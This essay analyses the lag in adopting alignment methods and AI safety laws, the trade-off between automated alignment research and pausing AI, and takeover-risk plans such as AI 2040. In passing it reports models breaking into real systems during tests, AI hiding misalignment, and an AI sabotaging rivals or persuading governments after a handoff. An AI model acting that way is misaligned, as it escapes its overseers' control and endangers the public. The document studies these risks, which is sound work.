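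Once managers accept the cost of a practice, they can make it company policy without outside approval. On February 19, 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it offers rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal with an automated system on October 6, almost three months early.

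AI labor probably accounts for much of the time saved. But Anthropic also had to compare the system with people, and for that it used what outsiders found through reward programs from April 20 to September 11. That period covered nearly five of the project's seven and a half months, and more AI agents would not have made a fair comparison possible any sooner.

A company that writes such a policy can change it just as easily. Anthropic keeps a public record of the goals it has completed or modified, but it also decides which goals to modify. Outsiders who want a commitment that holds even if the company changes its mind need a law.

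### Standards, laws and enforcement

American states have turned some company policies into legal duties. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a broadly similar safety framework, took effect in January 2026. The governor had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, so supporters had to start again in the next session. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

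New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and the governor signed it that December, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for such reports. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so bad publicity may matter more than the fine.

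Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start only in 2028. Under Anthropic's voluntary alternative, evaluators from several organizations would work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This could start much sooner because it needs no legislation, but Anthropic could also end it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI companies expect to automate AI research completely in 2027 or 2028, so people might no longer be directing that research when the Illinois audits begin.

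These state laws do not prescribe a particular alignment method, so a company can adopt a new technique by revising its framework, without waiting for a change in the law. But the company also decides what counts as good enough. It would help outsiders judge this if companies reported comparable information, but each company now chooses what to disclose about its use of AI agents and how to measure it. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government center to set up a task force that would quickly write a minimum standard for these disclosures.

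The European Union's more detailed rules have taken longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and lawmakers adopted it in June 2024. Its requirements for high-risk uses, such as some AI systems in hiring and law enforcement, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. But the technical standards for compliance were not ready, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the requirements now apply to standalone systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028.

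The amendments did not change the dates for the rules on general-purpose models, which matter more for alignment. Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2, 2025, but Your AI Reference notes that penalties for them did not apply until a year later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments also expand the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office. Enforcement depends on whether the office can recruit people who understand the models, and AI companies also want to hire them.

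European lawmakers moved quickly when they faced a deadline. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they wanted the postponement in place before August 2, 2026. The postponement entered into force on July 27.

| Change | From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Paper, June 2017 | OpenAI's default models, January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
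| Probes | Paper, 2016 | Gemini, by January 2026 | About 9 years |
| Translating internal activity into words | Paper, May 2026 | Production monitors, by December 2026 | Under 7 months |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Paper, March 2025 | Not running in OpenAI's test, July 2026 | At least 16 months |
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | California law in force, January 2026 | 2 years 3 months |
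| New York's RAISE Act | Passed, June 2025 | In force, January 2027 | About 19 months |
| Illinois audits | Signed, July 2026 | First audits, 2028 | At least 17 months |
| EU rules for standalone high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | Application, December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |
| Postponement of those EU rules | Proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 months |

The lags in the table can't be meaningfully averaged because the rows start and end at different steps. People are also more likely to notice techniques that companies adopted than ones they ignored. Still, the lags vary enough to matter. The shortest lag between a paper and its use involved one company using its own invention.

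### Is AI capability the bottleneck?

Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months, presumably because they expect AI research labor to grow rapidly. If the amount of labor doubles every three months, 75% of all the labor up to a given date is done in the six months before it, and 94% in the twelve months before it. Work done today would then contribute little to the total.

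*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, rejects this forecast. It disputes what it calls the "big" version of the case for automated alignment research, which assumes that a lack of AI capability limits alignment research, so productivity will rise along with the risks from more capable AI. The paper argues that the main obstacles are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity.

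If this is right, the calculation above measures the wrong thing. A regulator can't double its experienced staff every three months, and auditors need time to learn how a company works. Institutions would have to build this capacity before the critical period, so work done today would matter a great deal.

Other researchers see different bottlenecks. Africa thinks the bottleneck is formalization and strategic judgment, and advises the field to stop funding the capacity to carry out experiments, because AI is making that capacity cheap. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Better institutions could help with both problems, for example by employing more senior researchers. But a sufficiently capable and trustworthy AI could also supply the missing judgment, in which case intelligence would be part of the bottleneck.

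Carlsmith argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that companies have commercial reasons to clear obstacles that alignment research shares with other kinds of automated work. The essay is older than the ICML paper, but this point also works as a reply to it. For instance, a company that wants to automate capabilities research must give its agents access to code, chips and data, and alignment researchers can then use the same arrangements. Companies have much less commercial reason to clear obstacles that only alignment research faces.

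*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) offers an indirect test. It studied groups of AI agents under different rules, including rules about who could see which information and what incentives the agents had. Better rules helped more than smarter agents when the rules removed an obstacle that capability alone could not, such as evidence not reaching the agents who needed it. But sanctions had no effect when nobody could observe the violations, and capable models could do some of what the simpler rules did. Many of the settings were artificial, and a company or a parliament is much harder to redesign than a group of agents. Still, these results suggest that neither intelligence nor institutions will be the bottleneck everywhere.

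How much institutions matter also depends on the kind of alignment work. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes alignment experiments, conceptual research, and "direct alignment work", which makes a particular AI system more aligned. Direct work produces a changed model, so almost nothing remains to adopt. When Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours, no legislature or standards body had to act. Managers would still have had to decide whether to release the result, and they would have needed a good way to measure alignment. Cotton-Barratt groups designing such measures with conceptual research for the purposes of automation.

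*Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* takes the institutional view further, arguing that alignment methods are more likely than not already good enough for safety. A commenter disagreed, arguing that future AI may differ from today's in ways that make alignment much harder. In that case, institutions would need new research results to adopt, and strong institutions alone would not produce them.

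### The steps that AI can shorten

Suppose a company needs three months to reproduce a research result, six to build a production version and two for its managers to accept the cost. It adopts the result after 11 months. If AI agents do the reproduction and engineering ten times faster, adoption takes just under three months, and the managers' decision accounts for more than two thirds of that time.

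Suppose a government wants to require the technique by law. Drafting takes two months, the legislature takes nine and companies get a year to comply, bringing the whole process to 34 months. If agents also draft the rules ten times faster, the process still takes about 24 months. Under these assumptions, a company could adopt a new result within the forecasters' 6-to-12-month period, but a law written in response to that result would come too late. A broad law passed beforehand could still apply if it left room for new techniques.

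AI cannot speed up political agreement in the same way. It could draft a bill in minutes, but legislators still have to pass it, and a governor can veto it, as happened in California. Some of the delay is deliberate, because hearings and consultations give people who would be worse off under the law a chance to object. AI labor also doesn't remove a company's reasons to put products first, and competition with other companies that use AI may strengthen those reasons.

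Some of these steps can go much faster in an emergency. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during tests. By August 31, it had improved its containment and monitoring and developed new practices for outside evaluators. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which Henry read in September, describes the monitor that had been missing as deployed. EU lawmakers banned AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images within eight months of a Commission proposal that did not include the ban.

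The two companies could react within weeks because they were mostly applying existing methods. But at the end of August, Anthropic had only early research on how faults such as motivated reasoning arise in its models. Urgency can help people apply a result sooner, but it does much less to produce a result that doesn't exist yet. Both companies also acted only after their models had broken into real systems, and they had time to respond because the damage was limited.

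## Whether delay replaces automated research or adds to it

AI companies had time to respond to the break-ins of 2026 because their models had done little lasting damage. With more dangerous systems, companies or governments would have to create that time in advance by holding back more capable models. Automated alignment research could make such a delay less necessary or more valuable, depending on what kind of work remains.

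### Time, waiting and work

Suppose an alignment project involves *F* years of fixed waiting and *W* researcher-years of divisible work. If people and AI together complete *r* researcher-years of useful work in each calendar year, the project takes *T* years:

*T* = *F* + *W*/*r*

Duplicated work doesn't count toward *r*. Any line of reasoning that people must work through themselves belongs in *F*, because adding AI agents doesn't shorten it. The table assumes two years of waiting and 1,000 researcher-years of work. The last column shows what an extra month is worth once the waiting is over.

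| Research per year (*r*) | Time needed (*T*) | Delay needed if dangerous AI is one year away | Work done in one extra month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 years | 11 years | 8 researcher-years |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 2 years | 83 researcher-years |
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 1.1 years | 833 researcher-years |

Automated research greatly reduces the delay a government needs to finish a known amount of work, so it is a substitute for delay when that is the goal. It also makes each month of delay far more productive, so the two are complements when the government wants as much research as possible before a deadline.

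Faster research can replace delay only up to a point. Doubling the research rate from 100 to 200 researcher-years a year shortens the project by five years, but doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 shortens it by only 18 days. The project takes at least two years at any research rate, so if dangerous AI is one year away, finishing the project first requires delaying that AI by at least a year.

Fast research can also make an otherwise too-short delay long enough. An international agreement that holds for ten years would end before a twelve-year project was finished, but it would leave ample time if faster research cut that project to three years.

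Nobody knows *W*, the amount of labor required. Suppose it could be anything from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold step equally likely. With three years, two of them spent waiting, the chance of finishing would be 33% at 1,000 researcher-years a year and 67% at 10,000. Under this much uncertainty, a fourth year would help equally at either speed, because it would double the work done and add 10 percentage points to the chance. With only two years, the chance would be zero in both cases, because waiting would take up all the time.

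### Adding to AI labor or multiplying it

The formula lumps human and AI research together. In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel describes two ways they might combine. In the additive model, alignment takes a certain amount of research, people do some of it, and AI does the rest. In the multiplicative model, people manage AI researchers, and the bottleneck is how well they can direct and judge the work. People who understand the subject better get more out of each AI researcher.

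Suppose people contribute 10 units of research and AI contributes 1,000. Doubling the human contribution raises the total by 1% if the two add, but by 100% if they multiply. Research that people do today therefore hardly matters in the additive model, while in the multiplicative model its value grows many times over at "crunch time", the final stretch before very powerful AI. Gietelink Oldenziel suspects that many advocates of a pause rely on the additive model without saying so. Most of them admit that a pause can't last forever, so they must expect research to go faster later.

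One reader disagreed about what to do now. People who want AI to solve a problem could study the problem themselves or develop better ways of overseeing AI, such as monitoring and debate. The reader expected better oversight to help more, because it would let developers use more powerful models at the same level of risk, which would benefit everybody's research. The reader also expected that human expertise in the subject would not be the bottleneck for long.

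Gietelink Oldenziel replied that "the same level of risk" means little when experts' estimates of the chance of doom run from 0.0001% to 99%, and that narrowing the range requires the fundamental research the reader wanted to postpone. The reader answered that a safety team only has to be equally worried about two plans for using a model. This is a fair answer because comparing two risks is easier than measuring either one. But the comparison is only as good as the team's understanding, so the human factor still multiplies AI labor.

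Another reader thought the multiplier could be negative. This reader got useful answers from language models only on questions they could almost answer already, because the models usually gave several convincing wrong answers first. So people who understand alignment poorly might end up further from the truth with AI than without it.

### When to delay

If alignment research proceeds at 100 researcher-years per year, a one-year delay adds 100 researcher-years of work. At 10,000 per year, a one-month delay adds about 833. If human and AI work simply add up, a government that can manage only one pause should wait to use it until AI systems are capable researchers.

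The multiplicative model can reverse this advice. Suppose AI researchers will eventually do 10,000 researcher-years of work in one year, and an extra year of study beforehand would make people 20% better at directing them. That extra year would be worth 2,000 researcher-years, more than twice as much as the late month. The two options break even if the year of study makes people about 8% better, but nobody has measured the real figure.

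The date of a delay also matters for slow steps. An early delay gives people more time to finish the ones they can begin now, such as learning a subject or passing a law. It doesn't help with experiments on a highly capable model, which can't begin until the model exists. If agents can't start useful work until people have finished two years of conceptual research, a late pause would leave the agents idle while people did research they could have done earlier.

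The reader who favored oversight research similarly advised people to work before crunch time on whatever they need in order to use AI labor safely, and on problems that AI will hardly speed up, such as policy and very conceptual questions. The reader also recommended looking for problems that a few years of effort could turn into ones AI can help with.

Critics of delay often have an early pause in mind. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the writer Maxwell Tabarrok, who asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Claude Mythos safe. Tabarrok observed that alignment had improved along with capabilities, and expected this to continue because customers want products they can control. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that he and his colleagues recommend quickly building AI as capable as top human experts, and pausing only then.

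Tabarrok's question is a good one to ask about a pause in 2023, when AI could do little research and the models from which researchers later learned the most did not exist. It is a much weaker objection to a pause when AIs are already doing expert-level research. But even in 2023, a pause would have given people more time for any slow steps that had to come first.

An early pause can also shorten the time available later. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo points out that computing power would keep growing during an agreement to pause. If the agreement collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much. Suppose a year's pause adds 100 researcher-years of alignment research, but the race afterward takes six months instead of a year. If alignment research during the race proceeds at 10,000 researcher-years a year, losing six months means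 losing 5,000 researcher-years. If the extra computing power also doubled that rate, the total would stay the same, but there would still be six months less for research that requires waiting. Kokotajlo proposes that the parties agree in advance that data centers built during the pause will not survive if the agreement collapses.

Governments that want to pause once AI can do expert research must start preparing before then, because they will need to build technology for verifying what rivals do in their data centers. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan that Larsen was defending, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that this technology is one to two years from being ready.

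Choosing when to slow down is also hard. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure whether superintelligence is close. He suggests that supporters and opponents of a slowdown agree beforehand on triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic, that would make everyone more open to one. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that people would keep such an agreement, because developers have already rushed past what once seemed like obvious red lines. These triggers also measure harm to society, which might come long before or long after AI becomes useful for alignment research.

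### Greenblatt's five plans

Proposals for handling powerful AI differ in how much delay they assume and how they use it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks five plans by the political will they require. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work and then hands over to AI quickly, even if the handoff is somewhat improvised.

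Under Plan D, the company isn't willing to slow down, so a small team inside it uses limited computing power to try to get useful research out of the AI and prepare a handoff that might plausibly be safe. Under Plan E, hardly anybody is trying, and the main task is to create political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Not all of that difference is due to time, because the plans with more time also assume more careful developers and much more money for safety. Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, based on how likely each situation is as well as how dangerous it is.

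### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, Greenblatt, Larsen, Kokotajlo and three others published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed version of the most ambitious option. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Larsen told Axios, in *First look*, that the transition should take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year.

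*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a plan with two pauses. In the first, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, inspect each other's data centers and stop all new training runs. Training resumes in 2030, with almost all AI research public. By 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and governments begin the second pause by stopping it from becoming more capable. These AIs then spend years working on alignment before a careful advance to superintelligence begins in 2040.

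Those AI researchers may not be fully aligned. Alexander explains that the plan relies on control at first. The AIs work in guarded data centers, watched by AIs from other companies and countries. Their first job is to help make AI researchers trustworthy. After that, the world could put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment.

The authors also compared their plan with alternatives. The plans' letters mostly match Greenblatt's, but Plan B now means sabotaging China's AI program to gain time. Hamamoto reports estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the authors, of how long the "takeoff" from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over the world would last under each plan. The last column gives the range of odds from five authors.

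| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 3 to 15% |
| B: sabotage of China's program | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8 to 15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 8 to 25% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 10 to 20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 25 to 50% |

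Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D, but Lifland thinks it raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points. Most of that gain must come from how the company uses its time and computing power. Plan A lasts almost five years longer than Plan C, and Lifland thinks it raises the chance by another 32 points, but it also adds cooperation and openness. Lifland isn't confident in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

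These estimates help explain why somebody might prefer Plan A but work on Plan C. Moving the world from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 points, about three times as much as moving it to Plan C. Working toward Plan C is the better choice for anyone who is more than about three times as likely to succeed at that as at moving the world to Plan A.

Even the people who wrote Plan A disagree about how safe it is. Lifland's 72% leaves a 28% risk of takeover, while Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under the plan. Greenblatt's 7% estimate from 2025 was for a similar plan. These estimates don't all measure the same outcome, but they vary widely for people who worked on a plan together.

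### Three months or a few years

Kokotajlo's view implies that delay and automated research might solve alignment together, though neither would probably be enough alone. He thinks a decade of research by people alone probably wouldn't solve it, and he finds it absurd to expect a solution in three months. But if people managed in that decade to create a billion honest, human-level AI researchers that think 100 times faster than people, he finds it plausible that those researchers would solve alignment in a few years.

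His estimate implies that if a billion such researchers still needed a few years, nearly all of that time would be fixed waiting, unless most of the copies merely repeated each other's work. Together they would do the equivalent of 100 billion years of human work every year, so *W*/*r* would be close to zero for almost any *W*.

Most of Kokotajlo's reasons concern waiting. He expects developers to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps restart training with a different design. A misaligned AI might hide its misalignment, so developers can't count on quick feedback. Safe training may also take longer because it needs more computation.

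Fast AI researchers could fit 25 to 125 years of progress into three months only if *F* is less than three months. The two sides can agree about how much labor AI will supply and still disagree about whether that labor can replace years of delay. To settle this, they would need to estimate how often developers will have to stop and retrain, and how long each stop will last.

### How much time AI needs after a handoff

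In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt and Stastny guess that an AI would need a lead of about one month over rivals once people had made it trustworthy and wise enough to defer to. That is much shorter than Kokotajlo's estimate of a few years, but the two figures cover different periods.

One reason the figure is so low is that the AI could gain more time as well as use it. It might help negotiate an agreement, persuade a government to act, sabotage a foreign rival, or share safety methods so that competitors became less dangerous. If every month of lead lets the AI gain another half month, an initial month stretches to two. With a gain of 0.9 months, the total is ten months, and with a gain of a full month, the lead never runs out.

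But this depends heavily on other people. An AI could draft a treaty in minutes, but governments might take longer than a month to discuss it, in which case the first month would gain nothing. Greenblatt and Stastny also admit that developers will probably not know how much lead the AI needs. Developers will have to guess how much of their lead to use on improving the handoff and how much to leave for afterward.

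The alignment roadmap by Greenblatt and Larsen in *AI 2040* addresses this choice for a world without a treaty, in which a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals. They advise the company to keep building more capable AI until it has a model that can take over safety research. They say it should then pause, use most of its lead to make that model trustworthy, and leave the rest of the lead for the AI to use.

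They prefer this late pause because more capable models speed up safety work more and more closely resemble the systems the company will have to make safe. They assume the company can keep its models under control until then. They would want it to pause sooner if it couldn't, or if rivals advanced mainly by stealing its models, since it would then give up almost nothing by slowing down.

Some people would object that any pause wastes labor, because the next model would be an even better alignment researcher. Greenblatt and Larsen agree if the company can control that model and AI ability is what limits the research. But they expect human understanding to be the limit. In that case, a smarter model would produce more unchecked results, and the company would have taken on extra risk for little benefit.

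Pausing for too long creates a different danger. Supporters of an early handoff warn that it can become a trap, in which each delay pushes the company toward a larger model that is harder to trust. Suppose a company has a six-month lead and its current AI needs three months for the work that follows a handoff. If the company spends four months testing, only two remain, so it decides to train a faster model. Training takes another month, which leaves one month for a model with no track record to do the work, so it must be three times as fast as the old one. If the company spends one more week testing the new model, it must be about four times as fast.

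A short lead would still be risky. Greenblatt and Larsen say that even if a company follows their roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome.

### A long pause without AI researchers

Nate Soares would prefer to shut down the development of more capable AI, an option that *AI 2040* calls Plan S. In the reaction that thezvi quotes, he calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but doubts that it would work. He expects people who use AI to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He suspects the honest conclusion would be that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and he thinks people would be unlikely to listen to it.

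If Soares is right, using AI labor to do more research mostly produces more mistakes, and a higher *r* doesn't make a delay more valuable. He still sees some merit in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown.

The main objection to a very long pause is that it may not last. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A government might also hide some of its chips. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of them, and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous lead. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until small groups could build dangerous AI. During a long delay, the world would also face the risks of pandemics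 and nuclear war without the help that safe AI might provide.

One participant in the online discussion proposed that a shutdown should also dismantle the factories and machines that make advanced chips, so that if the agreement later failed, the race would restart with less computing power instead of more. Someone replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter far more in a world where nobody else had many. By 2040, such a project might be only a few years from automating AI research.

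Because Plan A makes AI research public, somebody could find and publish a method so efficient that dangerous AI no longer needs a large data center. One critic therefore favored restricting the spread of new research, and thought this would slow AI more than controlling chips would. The plan's authors hope that companies will have less reason to look for such methods if they can't keep them secret. They want most progress to come from larger training runs, which are easier to stop.

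If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely. The agreement would then need to last as long as a shutdown would need to, although its authors chose Plan A partly because they doubted that a shutdown could last.
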